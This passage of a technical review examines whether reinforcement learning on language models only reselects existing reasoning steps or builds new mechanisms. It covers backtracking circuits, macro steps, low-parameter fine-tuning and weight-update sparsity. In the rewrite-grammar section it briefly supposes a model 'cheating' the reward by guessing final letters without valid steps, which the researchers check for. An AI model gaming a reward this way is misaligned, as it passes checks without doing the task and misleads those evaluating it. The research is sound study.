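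Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions added many emergent heads. About half appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most were still there at the end. GRPO on the same problems added fewer heads. Their number rose and fell with the reward, and only a small set remained at the end of training. Distilled models resembled the fine-tuned one. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways instead of building new ones, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' contrast between RL and distillation.

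"Emergent" is a misleading word for these heads, since a transformer has the same heads before and after training. A head is called emergent when its connections score high enough to enter the circuit, but it may have been useful before then. Halving the output of GRPO's emergent heads in the base model reduced the model's AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, so those heads already mattered before RL. The same change also raised the model's score on an easier set of mathematics problems from 56% to 63%, which makes it hard to say what the heads do.

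The tests on distilled models were just as mixed. Switching off emergent heads lowered the 1.5B model's score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of only one problem, but raised the 7B model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four. The trained models' inputs also start with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem", so some of the heads may just produce a new style of writing.

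The contrast with supervised fine-tuning was weaker in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where GRPO activated many heads after about 500 steps. Park and colleagues speculate that this model was worse at mathematics to begin with, so RL had to improve a wider range of skills. This explanation fits the behavioural experiments, where the effect of RL depended on what the model could already do.

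*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a much simpler task, Tic-Tac-Toe. It used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested their internal states for seven concepts. RL neither added nor removed information about these concepts, but it changed which features were most prominent in the middle layers. The models could still have learned a concept that the study didn't test for.

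### A circuit for backtracking

Backtracking, where a model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach, is one of the most visible changes after reasoning training, so it is a good test of whether training builds new behaviour or reuses what the model already had.

In the 2025 workshop version of *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a steering vector for backtracking from the internal states of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector caused backtracking in a distilled version of that model but not in the base model itself. The base model already represented something related to backtracking, and distillation seems to have connected that representation to the behaviour. This doesn't show that RL would make the same connection, because the experiment used a distilled model.

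*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) studies models trained with RL and traces the full circuit in one of them. The circuit has four parts: a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the solution so far is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces words such as "Wait". The base model already has the sensor, the evaluator and the actuator, and RL adds the gate.

This supports the view that RL mostly changes selection, because the gate determines when the model backtracks. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL adds nothing to the weights. The gate is spread across many directions in the network's internal states, and steering along a few directions can't reproduce it. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid didn't need to reproduce such a gate with a few vectors, because the RL-trained model ran alongside and handled the selection. Their results are therefore compatible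 with RL having built a complicated new part for selection. A later section discusses whether that counts as a new mechanism.

The models' higher accuracy doesn't seem to come from the gate, though. Removing the internal signal behind backtracking cut backtracking by about half in several families of models, on mathematics and other reasoning problems, without changing their accuracy. The decision to backtrack also comes before the model writes "Wait". *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* similarly found that probes on a model's internal states can partly predict backtracking one step ahead.

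About half of the backtracking remained, and the instances that survived may be the most useful ones. Adding more doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers according to a fixed rule, accuracy on AIME fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. When they inserted it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Yet the RL-trained model used the word almost six times per answer on average.

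*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that correct answers contain less backtracking than incorrect ones, but that could be because models backtrack more on hard problems. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared models trained to search by backtracking with models trained to write solutions directly. The direct models did better on Countdown, the number game from the previous section, when they could make several attempts, but the backtracking models were consistently more accurate on Sudoku.

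## Can RL turn several written steps into one new operation?

In most of the experiments so far, the model had enough room to write out every intermediate result, so RL could raise the reward without making any single step do more work. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, includes problems that the model can solve within the length limit only by using macro steps, which are single written steps that do the work of several primitives.

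### A puzzle with a length limit

The researchers made up a language of 20 letters, with rules for expanding a letter into a longer string. For example, one rule expands b into sqjg. The model can also apply a rule backwards and contract sqjg to b. No two rules produce the same string, so it's always clear which letter a string contracts to. These single expansions and contractions are the primitives.

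They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random sequences of expansions and contractions. Each line gives the current string, the rule and where it is applied, and the new string, which starts the next line. The pretraining data therefore contains no macro steps. We can't be as sure of that for Yuan and colleagues' Llama model, because it learned from ordinary text.

For RL, the researchers started from one letter, expanded it several times, and gave the model the result. The model had to contract it to the original letter. To get from bbimrgdg to b, it can write four steps:

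1. Contract imr to q, which gives bbqgdg.
2. Contract gd to j, which gives bbqjg.
3. Contract bb to s, which gives sqjg.
4. Contract sqjg to b.

The answer earns a reward of 1 if it has the right format and ends in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. Answers are limited to 256 tokens. The shortest solution made of primitives fits within this limit at level 1, but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. RL used only levels 1 to 3.

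To solve a level 2 problem, the model has to save a step. Suppose ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a. With primitives, the model turns bae into bc and then bc into a, while a macro step turns bae into a without writing bc. The model can also save a step by making two separate contractions at once, called a parallel contraction.

A third way is to cheat, since the reward doesn't check that each step follows the rules. A model could jump from a long string to a random letter and be right about one time in 20. Cheating would be easier if the model could see the target letter, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it can. A high score alone would therefore prove little, but the researchers know every rule, so they could check each step and label it as primitive, macro, parallel or invalid.

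### How the macro steps appear

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. After RL, the model could solve problems at both of those levels within 16 attempts. The test is small, but the pretrained model failed all 16,384 attempts at each of the two levels, so its success rate there was probably below 1 in 5,000.

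The pretrained model had a few successes at levels 2 and 3, where no solution made only of primitives fits within the limit. It must therefore sometimes have taken a shortcut, valid or not, which gave RL something to reward.

During about the first 5,000 training iterations, successful answers consisted mostly of primitives, which RL made more reliable. Macro steps then became more common and overtook primitives after about 12,500 iterations. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, the model was drawing on a stable set of shortcuts, since it had used most of its macro steps at earlier checkpoints. It makes sense that primitives became reliable first, because a shortcut earns a reward only if the rest of the solution is right.

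Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts too, but most of them were invalid. The researchers explain this by looking at which steps each method reinforces. Suppose GRPO samples G answers, of which n are correct. If a certain step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones, GRPO makes it more likely when

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

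is positive and less likely when it is negative. Say two of four answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones. The result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning learns only from the correct answers, so it reinforces the shortcut.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction, so the difference comes from learning repeatedly from small samples. This might also help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so much worse than RL on Yuan and colleagues' string problems, a gap that low support couldn't explain.

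The macro steps also depended on pretraining. The researchers varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. For example, if three expansions and one contraction were possible, the next step was a contraction one time in four at the weakest setting and four times in seven at the standard one. Stronger settings also produced longer runs of contractions. At the weakest setting, RL never reliably produced macro steps.

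To find out whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as an intermediate setting but fewer in a row. RL did little better with it than with the weakest setting, so the order matters. This is probably because a run of contractions puts bae, bc and a on neighbouring lines, so a macro step only has to skip a line.

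### Macro steps in a pretrained model

A revised version of the study adds a test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. One simple circuit has two gates, g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁, where ⊕ outputs 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. B always matches itself, so g₁ is 0, which makes g₂ equal to A. Writing these results on separate lines takes two primitives. A macro step goes straight from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

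The researchers gave the gates meaningless names and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what they do and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and limiting answers to 128 tokens. On circuits where removing one gate at a time would exceed this limit by one, two, three and four lines, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40, respectively, within 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. Every step in the solutions after RL was valid.

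Each problem used new variable names, so the model couldn't rely on memorised strings. The table shows how often it correctly used four kinds of macro step on test circuits where they applied. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Macro step | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
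| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third result suggests that the model learned something more general than two fixed patterns, though it may have tried this step during RL without any problem requiring it. In the first three rows, the part in brackets always has the same value, so the model can replace it with 0 or 1 and then remove the remaining gate. The model never used the step in the last row, which would require a new rule because X ∧ Y doesn't simplify by itself. RL seems to have merged steps the model already knew without teaching it new logic.

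### Has execution changed?

After RL, the model goes from bae to a in one step instead of two, without writing bc, so this part of the composition has become latent. Because execution has changed, the strong form of the selection-only claim is false for this model.

The strong form would be impossible to refute if its defenders counted every shortcut the pretrained model occasionally took as a primitive that RL only selected more often. A fairer test would start a macro step for the pretrained model, by telling it to contract `bae` to one letter, and check whether it writes `a`. If it usually does, the model had the skill before RL. The study doesn't report such a test.

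The weak form still holds, because with a longer limit the model could in principle solve the same problems using primitives instead of these macro steps.

The study also checks what the model writes but not how the network produces it. The network might have stored "bae becomes a" as a separate rule. The paper's example grammar has 38 rules, which by our count combine into about 200 two-step macros, few enough for a 12-layer network to learn one by one. The network might instead apply the two old rules in sequence, in different layers, in which case the second rule would have to be available in a late enough layer, as with the Dallas question.

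The test proposed for the capital of Texas would help here too. Researchers could teach the model that ae now contracts to d. If the model still turned bae into a, it would probably have stored the macro separately.

### Removing written steps during training

Supervised training can also move written steps into the network, and researchers have examined the resulting circuits more closely. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models on worked solutions, then deleted a few tokens at a time from the start of each solution and kept training until only the answer was left. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, and by the end it writes 408 immediately.

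GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two 9-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy, compared with 0% when it trained on answers alone. It was also about 11 times as fast as a version that wrote its steps. With 11-digit numbers, it still needed some of the steps, but keeping those gave over 70% accuracy at four times the speed.

On grade-school word problems, removing the steps cost much more. The table shows percentage accuracy.

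| Model | Writes all steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 35 | 17 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

Multiplication always follows the same procedure, while word problems need different operations in different orders, which may be why they are harder to do without writing out the steps. These are old models, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

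Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a two-layer network trained with the same method to multiply 4-digit numbers. It reached 100% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for a network trained on answers alone. Giving the answer-only network 12 layers didn't help.

When two numbers are multiplied, the third digit from the right in the answer depends on three products of single digits, plus the carry from earlier digits. In the successful network, each first-layer attention head reads a pair of digits and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the network writes its answer, second-layer heads fetch the products they need. Linear probes also recovered the running total much more accurately from this network's internal states than from those of the unsuccessful network.

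So removing the text produced a new mechanism in the weights, in which internal states replace the written products. This kind of evidence is missing for the macro steps. The result comes from supervised training, though, and RL may produce something different.

The number of layers limits how much a network can absorb in this way. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the parity problem with hidden bits, whose written solution takes five rounds of pairing for 32 bits. The training method removes one round at a time and teaches the next layer to compute that round. After five stages, a five-layer network gives the answer in a single pass. The number of examples needed still grows only polynomially with input length.

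The proof uses a simplified transformer in which blank positions replace the removed steps. The network uses these positions to compute the results of each round in parallel. With this method, a plain chain of dependent steps would need one layer per step.

### Larger steps need more training

Matsutani and colleagues measured how much training data models need to learn larger steps. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on chains of addition, subtraction and multiplication, where each written step covered one, two or four operations. Each result was reduced to its remainder after dividing by 23. Training problems had 8, 16 or 24 operations, and test problems had 32 to 104.

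The more operations each step covered, the more training the models needed to reach the same accuracy. With enough varied data, skipping steps reduced accuracy only a little or not at all. On problems with 96 operations, Qwen2.5-3B scored 94% when it wrote every step, 92% when it wrote all the operations but skipped some results, and 88% when it skipped some operations as well. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 79%, 91% and 82%.

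With only 6,000 examples, training on them 64 times instead of once helped when the written steps named every operation, but hurt when the steps left some out. The models probably memorised those examples without learning the omitted operations.

RL then did the opposite of what it did in the rewrite grammar. Models that had learned to handle two operations per step could solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but were close to guessing when the number was odd. Matsutani and colleagues ran GRPO on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, rewarding only the final answer, and accuracy on odd numbers rose sharply. The responses grew longer at first and then shorter, which suggests that the models initially broke the pairs into single operations. By the end, they mostly used pairs and handled the leftover operation separately.

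Qwen wrote that last operation by itself, a kind of step it had never seen in fine-tuning. Llama, after fine-tuning on steps that named every operation, turned it into a pair by multiplying by 1, as in 10 × 1 + 2 = 12. Llama's solution is closer to pure selection, because the model used the kind of step it already had.

RL can therefore merge steps or split them, depending on what earns the reward. But it had to start from a model that could already write some useful steps. A model fine-tuned only on answers didn't improve with RL.

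### When does ordinary training reward shorter reasoning?

Longer reasoning takes more compute to generate, so developers often train models to write less. They can subtract a small penalty per token from the reward or set a limit on length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists several variants, including ThinkPrune, which tightens the limit during training, and DAST, which allows more tokens for harder problems.

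*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) analyses a token limit shared by several problems. Suppose the model has to solve ten problems within the limit and usually finishes seven. If writing less lets it finish an eighth with 80% accuracy, and its accuracy on the other seven stays the same, its average reward rises by 0.8/10 = 0.08. Under the shared limit, extra reasoning is penalized only if it uses tokens that another problem needs, whereas a per-token penalty applies even when the extra reasoning is useful.

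RL can shorten answers considerably. In *ExpThink* (2026), the average length of the shortest correct answer found for each problem fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000 over roughly 55 training steps. But this measure can only fall as the model makes more attempts, because it includes only the shortest answers found so far. The average length of all answers fell only from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tightened the length limit throughout training, and the share of answers over the limit fell at first, then rose as the limit became stricter.

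These results don't show that the models merged steps. Reasoning models often keep rechecking an answer after settling on it, so they can save many tokens just by stopping earlier, which is a change in selection. The rewrite grammar left no such option at its harder levels, because even the shortest solution made of primitives was too long. Ordinary length limits probably force a model to merge steps only once it has little repetition left to cut.

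It would also be hard to tell when this happens in ordinary mathematics, which has no complete list of primitives. A model that goes from 3(x + 4) = 27 to x = 5 in one line has skipped the intermediate result x + 4 = 9. That would count as a new macro step only if the base model couldn't already skip it.

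## Is a learned rule for choosing the next step itself a new mechanism?

Suppose that before RL a model needed two lines to solve 3(x + 4) = 27, and that after RL it writes x = 5 directly. If the primitives are dividing both sides and subtracting from both sides, the model has gained a macro step that combines them, so RL has changed execution. If the primitive is solving a linear equation, the model has the same skill as before and writes less. If the primitives are single tokens, the model now chooses "x = 5" where it used to choose "x + 4 = 9", which is a change in selection. The model is the same in every case, so the claim that RL changes only selection has no definite meaning until someone specifies the primitives.

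### How big is a primitive?

If the primitives are single tokens, the claim can't be false. Choosing a step means drawing a token, such as 'b', and executing it means adding that token to the text. The software always does this correctly, so every change in behaviour counts as a change in selection, even if training taught a model a new language from scratch.

Defining primitives very broadly creates the opposite problem, because any new combination a model learns then refutes the claim. For example, if "solve problems with two nested functions" is one primitive, a model that learns to solve them has gained a new primitive.

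The claim becomes testable if researchers fix the primitives before RL and check that each one works by itself. Qu proposes a procedure for this. Researchers take correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, but not from the RL-trained model, and divide each solution into primitives. They then give the base model the intermediate result and tell it which operation to perform, so that it has nothing to choose. The score for a problem is that of its weakest primitive:

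$$c(x) = \min_j q_j,$$

where qⱼ is the probability that the base model performs primitive j correctly. If a solution needs nine primitives at 99% and one at 40%, the average is 93% but the score is 40%, which better reflects the chance of finishing.

This prevents people from redefining the primitives once they know the result, but it doesn't show that the chosen primitives are the right ones. For example, func_16 could be split into comparing neighbouring characters and deleting one. The tests should also include partly finished solutions, because some operations fail alone but work inside compositions.

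### Choosing is also a computation

Suppose the primitives are single string functions, and careful tests show that RL did not change how the model executes them. RL could still have built a new mechanism, because the weights also have to compute which function to apply next.

Some choices about the next step require very little machinery. In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the model learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. If it could already tell the two types apart, it needed only a lookup table with two entries to choose the direction.

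A table doesn't work for nested functions. With 25 functions, there are 625 ways to nest two of them and nearly 10 million ways to nest five. To handle any depth, the model needs a rule that finds the next function from the structure of the expression.

A rule for choosing the next step can be simple. The first closing bracket in a nested expression always ends a call with no other call inside it. If the model rewrites the whole expression after each step, turning func_15(func_16('aab')) into func_15('ab'), it can always apply the function whose call ends at the first closing bracket. If it only lists results, it also has to work out which call each result belongs to. So how much computation the model needs to choose a step depends partly on what it writes. In mathematics, where a model may have to judge whether a partial result is worth pursuing, the rule is probably much more complicated.

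After RL on pairs of functions, Yuan and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 64% with two functions, 27% with three and about 15% with four. A memorised table of pairs wouldn't explain its success on the longer problems, which suggests that it learned a more general rule. But if each step were equally reliable at every depth and errors were independent, 64% on pairs would predict 51% with three functions and 41% with four. Either the rule became less reliable with depth or the longer strings made execution harder.

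If RL creates a selection rule that the base model lacked, that rule is a new mechanism in the weights, and so is the gate that RL added to the backtracking circuit. RL can therefore build something new even if it changes only how the model chooses its next step. It could also change how well the model executes a step without adding a mechanism, by making an existing skill more reliable.

The base model may already have the rule, though. A model trained on a lot of code might be able to tell which of two nested calls runs first, yet not use this ability when it solves a string problem. RL would then only have to get the model to use the ability on string problems.

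### How few numbers does RL need to train?

If RL had to build many new mechanisms, it should need to change many weights. Researchers have tested this by restricting what RL can change.

The most common restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Even at its smallest setting, rank one, this means training about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cite Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* for the finding that rank-one LoRA can match full training, and ask whether RL needs even that much. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

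$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices. RL trains only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices can share, so the whole update can have as few as one trained number. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO. We calculated the last column.

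| Model | Numbers trained | Before RL | TinyLoRA | Full RL | Share of full gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 504 | 32.7 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70 |

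Training just 13 parameters gave 91% accuracy on grade-school problems with RL, but only 83% with supervised fine-tuning.

The exact shares are uncertain because the scores before RL and after full RL come from another group's study. Morris and colleagues give two starting scores for the 7B Instruct model on grade-school problems, 76% and 88.2%, so part of the gain on that benchmark may depend on the prompt or answer format. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The researchers suggest the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

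Steering vectors are another way to restrict RL. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights and used RL to train one vector per layer. Across four models and two mathematics datasets, this gave about 80% or more of the gain from full RL when training and test problems came from the same dataset. Two of the base models scored below 2% before training, and the reward required the answer to be in a box, so some of their gain probably came from learning the format.

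The researchers conclude that RL amplifies skills the base model already has. However, their working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, and without that assumption the results are much weaker evidence for their conclusion.

### What does a small update rule out?

An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208 bits. Storing which of 2,000 entities answers a question takes about 11 bits, so the update can store at most 18 such facts. The table for rearranging five cups would need roughly 100,000 bits if its entries followed no pattern. An update this small therefore can't add much factual knowledge or many unrelated rules to a model.

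It can't memorise the answers to many training problems either. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. If an update compresses to C bits and the researchers measure its average reward on m training problems with many samples each, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward on new problems of the same kind is lower by at most about

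$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1. For 200 bits and 10,000 problems, the drop is at most about 9 percentage points with 95% probability. For a million bits, the limit is more than 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing.

The compressed models kept 84 to 97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA training across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. But each tiny adapter was trained to imitate a larger one that had already been trained with RL. This shows that a very short description can capture most of what RL learned, though RL had the larger adapter's parameters to work with while it was learning.

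A short description can still specify a new computation if it builds on existing parts. Consider a unit that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, adds them to a fixed number b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. With b = −0.5, it computes OR, because it outputs 1 if either input is 1. Changing b to −1.5 makes it compute AND instead, because it then outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A steering vector shifts the inputs to many units at once, so it could in principle change what they compute in a similar way.

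A small change can also have a large effect by triggering an existing behaviour. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector in only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained model. The vector mostly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt, without any training, gave about 75% of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the word was "Step" and the vector's effect was weaker.

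The "To" result is clearly reuse, because the base model's own weights produce all the reasoning after the first word. For most small updates, researchers don't know whether they work like "To" or like the change from OR to AND. It would help to run few-parameter RL on a task where the base model can perform each function but can't combine them. The studies described here all used ordinary benchmarks instead.

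### How much does ordinary RL change?

Although 13 numbers can be enough, RL changes many more when it can adjust every weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that only about 5 to 30% of the weights had changed, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% or more. When they repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got models nearly identical to the originals.

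RL can change billions of weights while changing only a small share of them, although the small share is often taken as evidence that RL does little to a network. DeepSeek-R1-Zero differed from its base model in 14% of its weights, or about 94 billion. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and, unlike a low-rank adapter's, weren't confined to a few directions within them.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. RL usually runs in a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.01, a change has to reach about 0.00004 to change the stored value, while a typical RL step is around 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of their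 16-bit values stay the same. A more precise copy of the weights keeps the small changes, which can add up over many steps.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity with a method designed for this format and found that RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged. The lowest figures, 36 and 38%, are for models from a line of work that trained for over 3,000 steps. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise finds that RL changes more of the weights as training continues. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends heavily on the number format, learning rate and length of training, and provides little evidence about whether RL built a new mechanism.

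### How much can a model learn from right and wrong?

Another argument for reuse is that RL receives very little information. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the answer is. It provides less when the outcome is predictable, averaging about 0.08 bits per answer if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

*sft v rl* (2025) relays an estimate by John Schulman of Thinking Machines. With about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each, the rewards provide at most 320,000 bits, far less than a rank-one adapter with 3 million numbers can store. In supervised training, by contrast, every token provides information.

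320,000 bits is more than enough for RL to teach a new selection rule. It is 40,000 bytes, which can specify a substantial computer program, and the rule about the first closing bracket fits in one sentence. The argument does limit how many unrelated facts RL can teach, but it doesn't show that RL can only bring out behaviour the base model already has, which is the conclusion *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes people drawing from arguments like this.

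Morris and colleagues add that RL's training signal is unusually clean. If the same feature keeps appearing in correct answers, its effect adds up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant wording tend to cancel out. In supervised training, the model has to learn from every token of a worked solution, including those that don't matter. This could explain why RL works so much better than supervised training when only a few parameters are trained.

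### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test would train selection while keeping execution frozen. One copy of the base model would write each choice, such as "apply func_16 to 'aab'", and a second copy would write the result. RL would update only the first copy. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid can't separate selection and execution as cleanly. It steers only a small share of tokens, but they trained its vectors to make the RL-trained model's next token more likely, whether that token was part of a choice or of a result.

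Researchers could then train another model with ordinary RL and combine its choices with the base model's execution, and the other way round. Suppose RL raises selection from 50 to 90% per step and execution from 90 to 98%. On five-step problems, the success rates would be:

| | Base model executes | RL-trained model executes |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model selects** | 2% | 3% |
| **RL-trained model selects** | 35% | 53% |

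In this made-up example, better selection alone gives about 64% of the full gain. Better execution adds only one point if selection stays poor, but 18 points once selection has improved. These results would support the claim that RL mostly changes selection, but refute the claim that it changes only selection.

This test wouldn't show whether the improved selection uses a new mechanism. To find out, researchers could measure selection separately by giving the base model partly solved problems at various depths and asking which function comes next. If it usually answers correctly, it had the rule before RL. If it fails with many different prompts and worked examples, RL more likely built at least part of the rule, though a better prompt might still show that the base model already had it.

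Qu suggests a related measurement, in which the base model receives the first t steps of a correct solution and has to finish it. If H(t) is its success rate, then H(t) − H(0) measures how much those steps help. A large difference would suggest that the model has trouble composing the solution by itself. Repeating the test with the next operation named, and then with only the current result given, would help show whether the model has trouble choosing the operation or carrying it out.

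Another approach is to transplant the selection rule by copying RL's changes to particular attention heads or layers into the base model. The test would be whether the base model then chooses better next steps at unseen depths and whether its execution stays the same. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues did something similar with steering vectors. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its Instruct version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors. For the 7B models the figure was 55%, and vectors from the 7B mathematics model made the Instruct version worse.

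Steering vectors could also help distinguish a new rule from an existing one. A fixed steering vector adds the same numbers at every token, so it can't itself track which functions the model has already applied. Researchers could train one with RL on two-function problems and test it on five-function problems. If it did as well as full RL, the frozen weights would have to be doing the tracking, and probing the base model could show whether they already did so without the vector. If only full RL worked on the five-function problems, that would be good evidence that RL had built part of the selection rule in the weights.
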